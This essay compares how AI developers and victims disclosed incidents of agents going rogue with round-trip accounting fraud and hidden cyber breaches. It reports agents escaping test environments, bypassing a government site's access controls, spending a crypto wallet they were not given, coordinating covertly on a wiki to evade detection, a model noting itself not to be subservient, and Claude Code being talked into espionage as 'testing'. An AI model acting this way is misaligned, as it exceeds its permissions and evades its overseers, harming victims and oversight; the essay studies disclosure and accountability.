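In September, after the wiki story, OpenAI published a voluntary framework for reporting such behaviour, along with six cases. The company admitted that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal" (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). Some of the six cases had no outside victim. In one, a model in training left itself notes 27 times, telling itself not to be subservient to humans.

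*OpenAI discloses four more rogue incidents involving financial, medical, and government data* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the list had grown to 19 by October 16. Most of the incidents dated from May or June, and OpenAI discovered or disclosed them months later. In one of the two newest cases that OpenAI rated "critical", an agent got around a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. OpenAI did not name the website and did not immediately answer when Fortune asked which government ran it. In another case, a model spent money from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it, after reasoning that the funds were "effectively abandoned".

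The table sets these cases beside the July breach.

| Victim and perpetrator | Event | Victim told | Public told | Who spoke first | Victim named? | Words used | Victim's stake in publicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | July 10–13 | Found it; learned the source July 20 | July 16 | Victim | Yes | OpenAI: "unprecedented", "partner" | High: case for open models |
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | June 19 | September 10 | September 24 | Victim | Yes | OpenAI: "security vulnerability"; Albanese: "unacceptable" | Political: support for AI laws |
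| DseWiki (OpenAI) | May 24–July 2 | Saw spam June 2; notice from OpenAI unknown | September 4 | Researchers | Yes | OpenAI: "misalignment" | None apparent |
| Wikimedia (OpenAI) | Before October | Found it | October 5 | Victim | Yes | Januschewsky: attack, overloaded servers | Stopping the burden on its servers |
| Government statistics site (OpenAI) | June | Unknown | October | OpenAI | No | OpenAI: "critical" | Unknown |
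| Three organisations (Anthropic) | From April | From July 27 | July 30 | Anthropic | No | "Operational failure", later "misaligned" | Probably negative: embarrassment |
| Fourth case (Anthropic) | January | By September 9 | September 9 | Anthropic | No | "Misaligned" | Unknown |
| State Department (Anthropic) | May and August | Unknown | October | Anthropic | Yes | Department: systems not compromised | None apparent |
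| Philadelphia police (Anthropic) | July | Early October | October | Anthropic | Yes | Police: criticism of the delay | None apparent |

### Were victims with a stake quicker, warmer or more detailed?

Hugging Face went public three days after the intrusion ended, faster than anyone else in the table. It did not yet know who the attacker was, though it may already have wanted to promote open models. Who discloses first seems to depend more on who detected the event than on who gains from publicity. Hugging Face and Wikimedia detected the agents on their own and disclosed before the developer did. Anthropic's corporate victims had noticed nothing, so they could not have disclosed first, whatever their interests.

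A fairer measure of the perpetrator's conduct is how long it waited to tell the victim once it knew. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection but took at least 29 days to tell Australia. This fits the idea that a company is more forthcoming with a friendly victim. However, law enforcement already knew of the Hugging Face break-in, so waiting would have been dangerous. OpenAI was also in contact with Hugging Face already, as a customer, whereas it reached Services Australia through a public inbox. Anthropic contacted three organisations within three days although they had no apparent use for the publicity, which is evidence against the idea.

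The warmth of victims' responses fits the hypothesis better. Five victims' responses are known, from Hugging Face, the Australian government, Wikimedia, the State Department and the Philadelphia police. Only Hugging Face, the one AI company among them, praised the perpetrator. But if one of the five had done so for reasons unrelated to publicity, there would have been a one in five chance that it was Hugging Face.

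Unlike Hugging Face, Albanese and the police were also aggrieved that they had heard so late. The State Department had no AI business to promote, yet its statement supported Anthropic's account that little harm had occurred. But a government department has its own reason to reassure people about its systems. The two accounts could therefore agree because both sides preferred to present the incident as harmless, or simply because it was harmless.

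The evidence on detail mostly goes against the hypothesis. Hugging Face published a thorough technical timeline, but some of the fullest records come from cases where the victim had no stake in AI. Australia's emails, which show almost hour by hour who knew what, became public because a senator asked for them. Researchers could study DseWiki because its edit history was open to anyone. Anthropic published a transcript of the PyPI attack, the kind of record Delangue had been asking OpenAI to release. In each case, the details became public because someone with access to the records was willing or obliged to publish them.

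Developers also named victims that did not flatter them. Anthropic, for example, named a police department that later criticized it, but kept private companies anonymous. It wrote that it was working with two of those companies to repair the damage, so it consulted them but did not quote them.

### Why these cases cannot settle the question

The incidents differ greatly in seriousness. A company has more to explain when agents take over parts of Hugging Face's live service than when an agent submits incomplete forms. Only one victim, Hugging Face, clearly gained from publicity about AI, so no comparison can separate the effect of that gain from whatever else was unusual about the company, such as its size, its technical staff and its early discovery of the attack.

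The events of July also changed what every company did afterwards. Anthropic searched its records because of OpenAI's announcement, and OpenAI built its list after journalists exposed the wiki case. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had also hacked a company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three. By then, every developer had seen how the press treated OpenAI and had reason to fear that outsiders would find its own incidents first. A quick, frank report in August may reflect that fear more than anything about the victim.

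Finally, the comparison includes only incidents that someone disclosed. If victims without a stake in publicity usually stay silent, the cases that would best support the hypothesis are missing. Existing collections also depend on who discloses. In METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, 21 of the 24 incidents from public sources come from Anthropic's reports on its own models, and the other three come from an OpenAI blog post. A company that publishes more will have more incidents on the list, so these counts don't show that Anthropic's agents misbehave seven times as often as OpenAI's. METR adds that many public descriptions contain too little information to grade easily.

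### What a proper test would need

Researchers would need a much larger set of incidents, coded in the same way. For each one, they should record at least five dates: when the event happened, when the developer first saw signs of it, when it understood what they meant, when it told the victim, and when the public found out. The gap between the third and fourth dates would show how long the developer knew about the incident before telling the victim. Measuring only the total delay from event to publication would not separate this from delay caused by poor monitoring.

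The dates would have to come from documents, not automated news summaries. The OECD's incident monitor has two AI-generated entries for the DseWiki case. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) dates it to May 2023, and OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) dates it to spring 2024. Anyone relying on these entries would count one incident twice and calculate a delay of years instead of about three and a half months. Time zones can also change the date. AI Incident Database's *Government of Australia* page puts the Medicare breach on June 18, a day before the Australian date, though both can be right.

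The coders should rate each victim's stake in publicity before reading its statements, because a friendly tone might lead them to decide that the victim had something to gain. They should also record how serious the incident was, whether the victim detected it first, and whether the two organisations already did business together. They could then compare victims of the same developer in similar incidents, separating incidents before July 21 from those after it.

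The set should include near misses and incidents that companies have reported only in confidence, so that researchers can also count victims who did not go public. METR has obtained two cases from companies that shared them anonymously. Hoefer reports that US federal guidance published in October defines near misses involving AI agents and offers channels for reporting them. Those channels could eventually supply more cases.

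The tone of a disclosure is the easiest feature to code but may be the least informative, since a victim can be grateful and still tell the whole truth. A better measure would be the number of important facts that both parties knew at the time but left out of their first accounts. If shared incentives distort disclosure, that number should be higher when the victim also benefits from publicity, even among incidents of similar severity. Counting these omissions would require access to both organisations' records.

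## What happened in finance when both sides of a deal gained from a false figure?

In the early 2000s, US regulators investigated pairs of companies that had made each other's business look larger or more profitable than it was, and obtained records from both sides. Those companies arranged their deals in advance, and there is no evidence that OpenAI and Hugging Face did anything similar. But the cases show in detail how an outside check fails when the party that should object has no reason to.

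### How a round trip works

If company A reports a $30 million sale to company B, B has to record a $30 million cost. B does not want to look less profitable, so it will dispute an inflated bill, and A's auditor can ask B to confirm the amount. A false sale therefore usually requires an invented customer, or a real one willing to look less profitable to help A.

A round-trip trade removes B's objection. Suppose A sells B a million megawatt-hours of electricity at $30 each, and B simultaneously sells the same amount back at the same price. The deals cancel out, so no electricity flows and no money changes hands. If each company also has $100 million of real sales and $95 million of real costs, what its accounts show depends on whether it records the trades gross, as a separate sale and purchase, or net, as a single transaction worth nothing.

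| $ million, for each company | Real business only | With round trip, gross | With round trip, net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 100 | 130 | 100 |
| Costs | 95 | 125 | 95 |
| Profit | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Under gross recording, both companies appear to have grown by 30%. The price hardly matters to either of them. At $60, they would have appeared to grow by 60%. If A's auditor asks B to confirm the sale, B can truthfully do so. The only clue in these figures is that profit has fallen from 5% of revenue to 3.8%.

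### CMS, Reliant and Dynegy

CMS Energy, a Michigan utility company, wanted its small energy-trading division to look like a major one. The division's chief executive believed that some towns and cooperatives dealt only with highly ranked traders, and trade publications ranked traders by volume. In July 2000 the division, which had fallen to 56th place, calculated how much volume it needed to reach the top 20 and carried out a round trip with Reliant, a Texas energy company. The trade was worth $380 million in each direction, about 1,000 times the size of a typical power trade. More round trips followed every quarter. The Securities and Exchange Commission found that CMS had overstated its revenue by $5.2 billion in all. Its *CMS Energy Corp. and Terry Woolley* (2004) puts the overstatement at 36% of revenue for the first three quarters of 2001.

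Many people inside CMS knew about the trades. Tamela Pallas, who ran the division, had approved similar ones in her previous job at Reliant. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Tamela Pallas* (2008), her staff told the company's director of financial reporting that the trades were only for "puffing up the volumes" and suggested he delete the volume figures from a quarterly report. CMS published the figures anyway. Pallas later asked why the company attributed its growth to "lower margin" trading when the trades had no margin, and the chief financial officer dismissed her concern. The SEC (2004) had accused Pallas of fraud, but in the 2008 settlement it found only negligence.

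Outsiders had clues too. In June 2001 a trade publication noted that CMS and Reliant had traded about 20 million megawatt-hours with each other, which lifted CMS to 18th place. In August another reported that about 90% of the division's power sales went to Reliant. The division continued despite the publicity and looked for a second partner to make the pattern harder to see.

That partner was almost certainly Dynegy, another Houston energy company. The SEC's orders against the two companies do not name the other side, but both describe a pair of trades on November 15, 2001, totaling more than 25 million megawatt-hours. The trades were so large that the partner had to override the volume limits on its trading system.

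When the press reported on the trades in May 2002, both companies denied that they had added revenue. Dynegy said that the trades had added "zero to revenue and zero to volume" and had served to test its trading system, according to CNN Money (2002). CMS said it had recorded no revenue from them. That was true if CMS meant the November trades, whose revenue never reached its public filings, but it had recorded billions from earlier ones. Dynegy's statement was false. The SEC's *In the Matter of Dynegy Inc* (2002) found that a press release issued about a week earlier had included $236 million of revenue from the trades. Comparing the two companies' denials would not have revealed this, because they agreed.

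Reliant's part became public because reporters identified it as CMS's partner. The company's accountants had questioned the first trades in 1999, but its chief risk officer had told them to record the revenue. Its chairman nevertheless blamed "misguided employees" who cared too much about rankings, *CFO* magazine reported. The SEC's *Eddie Richard Meche* (2005) found that round trips inflated the revenue of Reliant's subsidiary Reliant Resources by 17.7% in 1999, 5.3% in 2000 and 10.6% in 2001. One partner asked for $50,000 to take part and received it, an example of the side payments in Tirole's model. The SEC mentions no such fee for the other partners, which had little to lose from a trade that cancelled out.

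Regulators were fairly lenient. CMS paid no fine to the SEC, and neither did Reliant, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Reliant Settles SEC Trading Probe*, although the commodities regulator, the CFTC, made Reliant's trading arm pay $18 million. Dynegy paid $3 million in a case that also covered a $300 million loan it had disguised as operating cash flow. The SEC (2002) said it imposed that penalty because Dynegy had not cooperated fully at first. Investors recovered far more, with CMS paying $200 million to settle shareholders' lawsuits, CFO reported. CMS's shares had fallen by more than 21% after it announced the SEC's inquiry, according to the Stanford Securities Class Action Clearinghouse.

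### Swaps that might have been real

The telecommunications companies Qwest and Global Crossing traded long-term rights to send data through other companies' fibre-optic cables. A carrier with spare capacity on one route might sensibly exchange it for capacity on another. But if it counted its sale as revenue immediately and spread the cost of its purchase over many years, the swap could raise its reported profit even if it did not need the capacity it had bought. An outsider could not tell a sensible swap from a sham without knowing what each company needed.

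Qwest turned to swaps when ordinary demand for capacity fell and it was about to miss its own growth forecasts. The SEC (2004) alleged that the company fraudulently recognised more than $3.8 billion in revenue between 1999 and 2002 through several schemes, including swaps. Qwest used backdated contracts and secret side agreements to hide that the deals did not qualify for immediate revenue. The other party to a side agreement knows about it, but investors do not. Three of Qwest's partners told Congress about theirs, according to Om.co's *We cut side deals, Qwest partners admit*, but only after a congressional committee had begun investigating. Qwest paid a $250 million penalty without admitting the allegations.

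The SEC found that Global Crossing had not adequately told investors that many of its sales were linked to purchases from the same carriers, and that some of the sales depended on those purchases. The company included these swaps in its "pro forma" results, which a company calculates by its own definitions. According to a statement at a U.S. House of Representatives hearing, the swaps raised pro forma earnings by $531 million, or nearly 50%, but none of this money appeared in the results prepared under standard accounting rules. The SEC found that the company had broken reporting rules. Three executives agreed to pay $100,000 each, according to the SEC's *Thomas J. Casey, Dan J. Cohrs, and Joseph P. Perrone*.

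Of these cases, this one most resembles a flattering account of an AI incident. The sales took place, and the company labelled its figures pro forma, but it left out the context that investors needed to judge them.

### Charter's suppliers and the Supreme Court

In late 2000 the cable company Charter Communications was about $17 million short of the revenue that analysts expected. It agreed to pay two suppliers an extra $20 for each set-top box, and they agreed to spend that $20 on advertising with Charter. Charter counted the advertising as revenue at once but treated the boxes as equipment, whose cost it could spread over several years. If a box lasted five years, Charter would show $20 of extra revenue and only $4 of extra cost in the first year, although it had gained nothing from the exchange.

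Charter's auditor had said it would accept the deals only if they were unrelated, negotiated at least a month apart and fairly priced. The SEC's *Charter Communications, Inc* (2004) found that Charter negotiated them together, then backdated the box contracts by a month. The suppliers paid four to five times what other advertisers had paid.

The suppliers, Scientific-Atlanta and Motorola, did not inflate their own revenue, because they recorded the deals as having no net effect. Their motive was probably to keep a customer. Motorola had a nearly identical arrangement with another cable company, Adelphia. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Motorola, Inc* (2007), Motorola asked Adelphia before signing to buy 100,000 boxes it did not need in return, and three months later insisted on another 150,000. A company may therefore support another's false account without caring about it. Similarly,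 an AI incident's victim might have no use for publicity but still want the perpetrator as a supplier, customer or investor.

Charter's investors sued the two suppliers, and the case reached the Supreme Court as *Stoneridge v. Scientific-Atlanta* (2008). The Court assumed the investors' allegations were true, including that Scientific-Atlanta had sent Charter documents falsely claiming higher production costs, but it ruled 5–3 for the suppliers. Under the main federal law against securities fraud, private investors must show that they relied on the defendant's deception. According to the opinion, which FindLaw reprints, Charter's investors had relied only on Charter's statements. The suppliers' acts "were not disclosed to the investing public" and were too remote to meet that requirement.

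The secrecy that helped mislead investors therefore also protected the suppliers from liability to them. Justice Stevens wrote in his dissent that Charter could not have inflated its revenue without the suppliers' knowing fraud. The majority worried that the investors' argument would expose every company that did business with a dishonest one to liability, but Stevens replied that only companies that had themselves deceived someone would be liable.

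*Stoneridge* closed one route to compensation but left others open. The Court noted that the SEC could still pursue those who assist a fraud, that criminal penalties applied, and that some states' authorities could seek fines and compensation. The SEC had already used its power to act against Adelphia's suppliers. Scientific-Atlanta agreed to pay $20 million, according to the SEC's *Scientific-Atlanta, Inc* (2006), and Motorola paid $25 million the next year. The SEC had to prove only that Motorola knew or should have known it was contributing to Adelphia's false reports, not that it intended to deceive anyone. Adelphia sued Motorola after going bankrupt, and the trust that took over its claims obtained $68 million, as Next TV's *Adelphia Fully Settles Motorola Lawsuit* reported.

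### Analysts who wanted the business

Stock analysts are supposed to judge companies independently, but many worked for banks that hoped to earn fees from the same companies. A company wants a favourable rating and the bank wants its business, so the bank can publish a rating that suits both without the two discussing a particular report. A company can also punish a bank whose analysts criticise it. Qwest's former finance chief testified that executives had stopped giving Morgan Stanley banking business because its analysts had angered them. Her notes from a 2001 meeting read "quietly close Morgan Stanley out of company", according to Light Reading's *A Congressional hearing on Qwest and GlobalX's capacity swaps turns up tussle*.

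In April 2003 ten large banks, including Morgan Stanley, agreed to pay about $1.4 billion to settle allegations of such conflicts of interest brought by the SEC, New York's attorney general and other regulators. The banks had to separate research from investment banking, stop tying analysts' pay to banking revenue, and give customers independent research for five years.

*Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations* (Kadan, Madureira and colleagues, 2009) compared ratings before and after the settlement and related rules from the same period. Favourable ratings became less common, and analysts whose banks did business with a company were no longer more likely than others to rate it favourably. However, those analysts were still reluctant to give unfavourable ratings, and recommendations overall became less informative to investors. The reforms seem to have worked better against undeserved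 praise than against silence about bad news. The study cannot fully separate the effects of the settlement from those of the other rules or the end of the stock-market boom.

### Which remedies worked?

Net accounting is the most direct remedy because it removes the reward. In March 2002 CMS's auditors made it record its 2001 round trips net, which removed $4.2 billion of revenue. That year US accounting authorities required energy companies to report gains and losses on trading contracts net, and a 2004 standard prevented companies from booking gains on exchanges that lacked commercial substance. Applying such rules doesn't require proof of dishonesty. But CMS and Reliant mainly wanted a higher ranking by volume, which net accounting would not have changed.

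Rules also depend on auditors receiving honest information. When Charter made its arrangement, an accounting rule already barred companies from recording revenue from barter deals without a clear value, and Charter evaded it with backdated contracts. At CMS, auditors noticed the first round trip within months but took well over a year to force a correction, partly because the division's controller told them about only one $50 million trade in a quarter that had about $2 billion of such trades.

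An auditor may also have its own incentive to approve bad accounts. The firm that advised Dynegy on the accounting for its disguised loan had sold the company the tax scheme involved. After the collapses of Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to companies they audit. This removed one such incentive, but it could not have helped Charter's auditor spot a false date.

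The same law requires chief executives and finance chiefs to personally certify their companies' reports, with criminal penalties for those who knowingly certify false ones. This makes ignorance a weaker excuse and gives executives a reason to ask how a figure was produced. Certification would have been less useful at CMS, where senior executives and the board had heard about the trades and did not see them as a serious problem. Congress introduced certification alongside many other reforms, so its separate effect is hard to measure.

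Liability for assisting a fraud is most relevant to cases where both parties gain, because it changes the second party's incentives. Motorola had treated its deal with Adelphia as costless until it faced a penalty. The SEC has applied the same principle to banks. *JP Morgan, Citigroup pay $255 million in Enron, Dynegy settlement* reports that when the two banks agreed to pay that combined sum over their dealings with Enron and Dynegy, an SEC official said the agency would "continue to hold counterparties responsible". In 2010 Congress made these cases easier by allowing the SEC to pursue people who assist a fraud recklessly, not just knowingly.

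Reporters, rather than any of these remedies, first exposed the energy trades to the public. A former Dynegy employee had told the press about the disguised loan the month before. Investigators and courts then obtained the records and imposed the penalties.

### Does the comparison hold for AI incidents?

Accounting rules define revenue, so an auditor with the records can calculate that CMS overstated it by $5.2 billion. But no standard defines an "unprecedented" cyberattack or specifies how much of an incident report should cover the perpetrator's earlier mistakes, so a regulator could not correct OpenAI's July 21 post by reclassifying a figure.

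But securities law also covers misleading descriptions. The SEC concluded that CMS's silence about its round trips would have been illegal even if its accounting had followed the rules. The SEC objected to the phrase "lower-margin" because it implied that the trades had some margin. The SEC's Rule 10b-5 forbids a company to omit a material fact if the omission makes its other statements misleading. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The rule applies to the purchase or sale of any security. The Dynegy case shows that a press release can break securities law.

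A statement about an AI incident could fall under the same rules. Suppose a developer selling shares told investors its test environment was "highly isolated", although staff knew that its models had escaped from it weeks earlier. Investors might reasonably ask whether the omission made the description misleading. OpenAI used that phrase in July, after some of its staff had seen agents reach the internet in May, but in a post about security, not an offer of shares. A fraud case would also have to show that the company intended to deceive or was severely reckless, though some provisions require only negligence. Facts that OpenAI had not discovered by July 21 would not count against it.

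Unlike Charter's suppliers, a victim that publicly endorses such an account makes a statement that investors can read. It would still be liable only if that statement was misleading and the other legal conditions were met. A victim that quietly agreed to leave something out would have more protection under *Stoneridge* from lawsuits by private investors, but not from the SEC.

Securities law also protects investors, whose interests differ from those of the public. Details of how agents coordinated an attack might matter greatly to other developers but have little effect on the share price. Investors could benefit from an account that makes a model seem powerful, at least until someone corrects it.

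The counterparties in the finance cases had suffered no harm, whereas Hugging Face had users to reassure and systems to repair, and its chief executive publicly asked the perpetrator for more information. Investigators could find evidence that the energy traders had prearranged their deals, but two companies that independently prefer the same emphasis leave no such evidence. The analysts' case is a better guide to that problem, because regulators could change the incentives behind favourable ratings without proving that each rating was dishonest. A similar rule for AI incidents could require the perpetrator and the victim to publish separate accounts and disclose any business or benefits they have exchanged.

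## What does cybersecurity show about hiding and advertising breaches?

The energy companies that made round-trip trades had to publish false figures to gain anything. A hacked company and its hacker can both gain by keeping the breach secret, because the company avoids lawsuits and the hacker avoids prosecution. Other breached companies want publicity, and so do some companies whose products the attackers used. Cybersecurity has a longer record of these situations than AI does, and it has some rules for dealing with them.

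### Uber buys silence

In 2016 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, was investigating the ride-hailing company Uber over a 2014 breach. Joe Sullivan, Uber's chief security officer and a former federal prosecutor, testified to the FTC under oath on November 4. Ten days later, hackers emailed him saying they had stolen Uber's data and wanted money to delete it. They had records on about 57 million users and 600,000 driver's license numbers, according to *Former Chief Security Officer Of Uber Convicted Of Federal Charges* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California). They had got in much as the 2014 intruder had, by finding login keys in Uber's code.

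Many companies run bug-bounty programs, which pay outside researchers for reporting security flaws. Uber used its program to pay the two hackers $100,000 in bitcoin, and in return they signed non-disclosure agreements. The appeals court's opinion, *United States of America v. Joseph Sullivan* (McKeown, 2025), recounts that the agreements recast the theft as "research" into "vulnerabilities". The agreements also falsely stated that the hackers had taken no data. The hackers first signed under pseudonyms, and after Uber identified them in January 2017, it made them sign again in their real names.

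This was collusive disclosure based on a written contract. The hackers got money and a document that made them look like researchers, and Uber hid a second, larger breach from the agency investigating the first. The drivers and users whose data the hackers had taken were victims too, but nobody consulted them.

The secret lasted about a year and came out after Uber changed its leadership. Sullivan had told the chief executive, Travis Kalanick, about the signed contract but had kept it from the general counsel. In the autumn of 2017, Sullivan told Kalanick's successor, Dara Khosrowshahi, about the hack but claimed the hackers had downloaded nothing. Khosrowshahi discovered the truth, fired Sullivan and disclosed the breach that November. As a new chief executive, he had much less to lose from exposing the deal than the people who had made it.

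In October 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of misprision of a felony, which means knowing about a felony and concealing it. A judge sentenced him to three years' probation and a $50,000 fine, according to *Former Chief Security Officer Of Uber Sentenced To Three Years’ Probation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California. On appeal, Sullivan argued that the agreements had authorized the hackers' access after the fact, so there was no felony to conceal. McKeown and two other judges rejected this in March 2025, and the full court declined to rehear the case that November. His direct appeal ended when the Supreme Court refused to take the case, according to its *Order List* (2026) for June 29.

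A victim therefore cannot turn a computer crime into authorized research by signing a contract with the criminal. But the obstruction charge required a pending federal proceeding, and Uber conceded that it owed the FTC the information. A company that nobody is investigating could make a similar deal without committing that particular crime.

Hiding the breach also endangered others. Prosecutors said that after Sullivan helped cover up the Uber hack, the hackers broke into another company, Lynda.com, and tried to ransom its data too.

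### Ransoms, and a gang that reported its victim

Ransomware gangs routinely encrypt a victim's files, steal copies, or both, then demand money to restore the files or keep the data private. A victim that pays has a reason to say little, and the gang has a reason to keep its word, since later victims won't pay a gang known to break its promises.

This bargain has become harder to strike. The law firm Debevoise (2023) wrote that a falling share of companies were paying, and that gangs were responding with more aggressive pressure. In November 2023, a gang called ALPHV, or BlackCat, took the unusual step of reporting a victim to the SEC. It had stolen files from MeridianLink, a California company that provides lending software to banks, and had received no reply to its demands. Its complaint was that MeridianLink had failed to disclose the theft.

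The pseudonymous blogger Dissent published the gang's complaint in *AlphV files an SEC complaint against MeridianLink for not disclosing a breach* (2023). Writing like a concerned shareholder, the gang raises "a concerning issue" about MeridianLink's compliance with a new rule that gives companies four business days to report a serious breach.

The gang had misread the rule. It was not yet in force, and the four days start when a company decides that an incident is material to investors, as SecurityWeek's *Ransomware Group Files SEC Complaint Over Victim’s Failure to Disclose Data Breach* (2023) pointed out. MeridianLink had not announced such a decision. The gang also dated the attack to November 7, while MeridianLink dated it to November 10 and said it had found no evidence of access to its production systems.

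The complaint still informed the public. Within hours, MeridianLink confirmed an incident it had not previously announced. The attacker and victim had opposed interests, and outsiders learned more from their dispute than Uber's users had learned during a year of cooperation between Uber and its attackers. Neither party was a reliable witness, but each gave a date and a description that an investigator could check against the company's records.

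Disclosure rules can weaken or strengthen a gang's position in such bargains. A company that has already told the public has no reason to buy the gang's silence about the breach, though it might still pay to keep the stolen data private. But the gang has an extra threat to use against a company that has not yet reported the breach. Critics have jointly petitioned the SEC to rescind its disclosure rule.

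### Do companies hide their worst breaches?

Uber and MeridianLink are individual cases, and successful cover-ups never become known. *Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018) looks for signs of concealment in share prices. It covers 276 attacks on 156 publicly traded US companies between 2010 and 2015, sorted by how each attack became public.

In 143 cases, the company disclosed the attack before outsiders found it, or at the same time. In 47, the company knew about the attack for at least two days without disclosing it, and then an outsider discovered it. In the other 86, an outsider discovered the attack and the company said, or implied by not responding, that it was immaterial. For each attack, the researchers measured how the company's shares performed against the whole market, starting one trading day before the news.

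| How the news came out | Attacks | Change after about three days | Change after about a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company disclosed it | 143 | −0.33% | −0.72% |
| Company withheld it, outsider found it | 47 | −1.47% | −3.56% |
| Company called it immaterial | 86 | +0.27% | +0.95% |

The falls after withheld attacks were statistically significant, while those after disclosed attacks were too small to distinguish from chance. Among companies that had stayed silent for at least 14 days, the one-month fall was 4.83%.

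The share-price gap probably overstates how much worse the hidden attacks were, because investors who learn that managers concealed a breach may also wonder what else they are hiding, and sell for that reason. Amir and colleagues therefore looked at two measures of the attacks themselves. On a ten-point severity index, withheld attacks averaged 4.92 and disclosed ones 4.32, a modest difference that was significant only at the 10% level. The companies' own damage estimates averaged 1.81% of their market value for withheld attacks and 0.62% for disclosed ones, but only 32 estimates were available and the gap could be due to chance. All the evidence suggests that companies announce small breaches and hide large ones.

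The researchers also estimated how suspicious investors must be before a manager discloses a breach. They used Dye's model, in which investors cannot tell whether a silent manager has anything to hide. If the manager discloses, the shares fall by the full loss. If he stays silent, they fall by the average loss that managers hide, multiplied by the chance that he is hiding one. He discloses losses up to the cutoff where the two falls are equal, and hides larger ones.

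Suppose that disclosed losses are spread evenly between zero and the cutoff. The cutoff is then twice the average disclosed loss, or 2 × 0.72% = 1.44%, and the chance is

1.44 ÷ 3.56 ≈ 0.40.

A manager whose breach would cost shareholders 1.44% therefore gains by hiding it unless investors already think there is at least a 40% chance that he is hiding one. The 40% figure assumes an even spread. Without that assumption, the cutoff could be as low as the average disclosed loss, which would lower the 40% to about 20%. Investors would ordinarily put the chance far below either figure for a company that has announced nothing.

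The companies that hid attacks also had fewer stock analysts watching them, an average of 10 compared with 14 for the companies that disclosed, and they had reported more weaknesses in their financial controls. Technology companies made up 22% of the disclosing cases and 9% of the withholding ones. The researchers thought that technology companies might fear lawsuits more, but acknowledged that they might instead be better at finding and fixing breaches. Their summary, *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), suggests that companies usually stay silent to avoid litigation, which follows almost every disclosure.

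They also noted that public companies disclosed about 300 attacks in the period, while Verizon counted more than 20,000 breaches in the US private sector. That comparison is weak because most private-sector businesses are not publicly traded. The study also cannot include breaches that nobody discovered, and these may differ from the 47 that outsiders found.

Managers can also profit personally from the delay. Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) found significant insider trading before news of withheld attacks came out. Managers were less likely to trade this way where state law clearly required them to report attacks than where they had discretion. The finding supports rules that define a reportable event in advance, because a standard like "material" lets the people who benefit from waiting decide which attacks meet it.

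OpenAI's conduct fits the pattern in one respect. It quickly admitted its part in the Hugging Face break-in, which was already public, but was slow to report the Medicare breach, which Australian officials had not noticed.

### Why breached companies call their attackers sophisticated

Once a breach is public, the victim can still influence who gets the blame. The communication scholar Timothy Coombs, whose theory of how organisations respond to crises is widely used, argued that people hold an organisation least responsible when they see it as a victim and most responsible when they think it could have prevented the harm. A company that lost data because it ignored a software update could have prevented the harm, but it looks more like a victim if it describes its attacker as sophisticated or as working for a foreign government. That description also reassures customers that ordinary criminals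 could not do the same.

The description can be true and still mislead. In 2020 US prosecutors charged four members of China's military with stealing data on about 147 million people from Equifax, a credit-reporting company, in 2017. The attackers worked for a government, but they got in through a known flaw that Equifax should have fixed, because an update had been available for about two months.

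Blaming a government can be expensive, too. The drug company Merck suffered heavy losses in the 2017 NotPetya attack, which the US and British governments attributed to Russia. Merck's insurers refused to pay because their policies excluded warlike acts. A New Jersey appeals court sided with Merck in 2023, but insurers have since written new exclusions for state-backed attacks. A company therefore has a financial reason to be careful about naming a state. It has much less reason to be careful about calling an attack "sophisticated", since no insurer or regulator has to test that claim.

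It is much less certain that such language works, and share prices provide little evidence. Tosun's *Cyber-attacks and Stock Market Activity* found that returns fall and selling increases when a company first discloses a hack, but only briefly. An average over many hacks cannot show whether companies that blamed a powerful attacker did better than they otherwise would have. In the sample that Amir and colleagues studied, the typical disclosed breach cost shareholders so little that there was almost no loss for a clever description to reduce.

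Even a comparison between breaches by states and breaches by criminals would be hard to interpret, because the attacks themselves differ. A state might steal secrets and never sell them, which would harm customers less than fraud. A better test would be to give people the same account of a breach, change only the description of the attacker, and ask how much they blame the company. Half the participants should also be told that the company had left a flaw unrepaired, to show whether the label still helps the company once its own mistake is known. An equivalent test for AI incidents would vary whether the account calls the model "state-of-the-art" and whether it mentions earlier warnings.

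### FireEye's useful publicity

FireEye, a US cybersecurity company, had a strong incentive to exaggerate its attacker's skill, because companies hired it to investigate breaches and being hacked itself was especially embarrassing. On December 8, 2020, its chief executive, Kevin Mandia, announced that intruders had stolen the tools FireEye used to test its customers' defences. He attributed the attack to "a nation with top-tier offensive capabilities".

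The announcement made FireEye look as good as an admission of a breach could. But with it, FireEye published more than 300 countermeasures that let other organisations detect or block the stolen tools. These were useful whether or not anyone believed Mandia's description of the attacker.

Five days later, FireEye revealed that the intruders had got in by hiding malicious code in updates to Orion, a network-management program made by SolarWinds. About 18,000 organisations had installed the tampered updates, and US officials later said the attackers had gone on to compromise nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. FireEye published technical signs of the attack so those organisations could search their own systems instead of relying on its word. In April 2021 the US government attributed the campaign to Russia's foreign intelligence service, which supported Mandia's judgment.

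FireEye's shares fell sharply the day after it first announced its breach, but going public did not go against its interests, because the SolarWinds discovery then advertised the skill it sold. The publicity was valuable because thousands of strangers could test FireEye's claims, and some of them had strong reasons to object to any errors. SolarWinds, for example, would have gained a great deal by showing that its software was safe.

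Hugging Face's July 29 timeline was partly similar, since defenders could use the evidence in it. But while technical evidence can confirm what an attacker did, it seldom shows what the company behind the attack knew. Other organisations could not learn from their own systems whether OpenAI had ignored warnings in June.

### Anthropic and the AI-run espionage campaign

In November 2025 Anthropic published the fullest account of an espionage campaign that had used its own tool. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* attributed the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to target about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them. It persuaded the model that the work was legitimate security testing.

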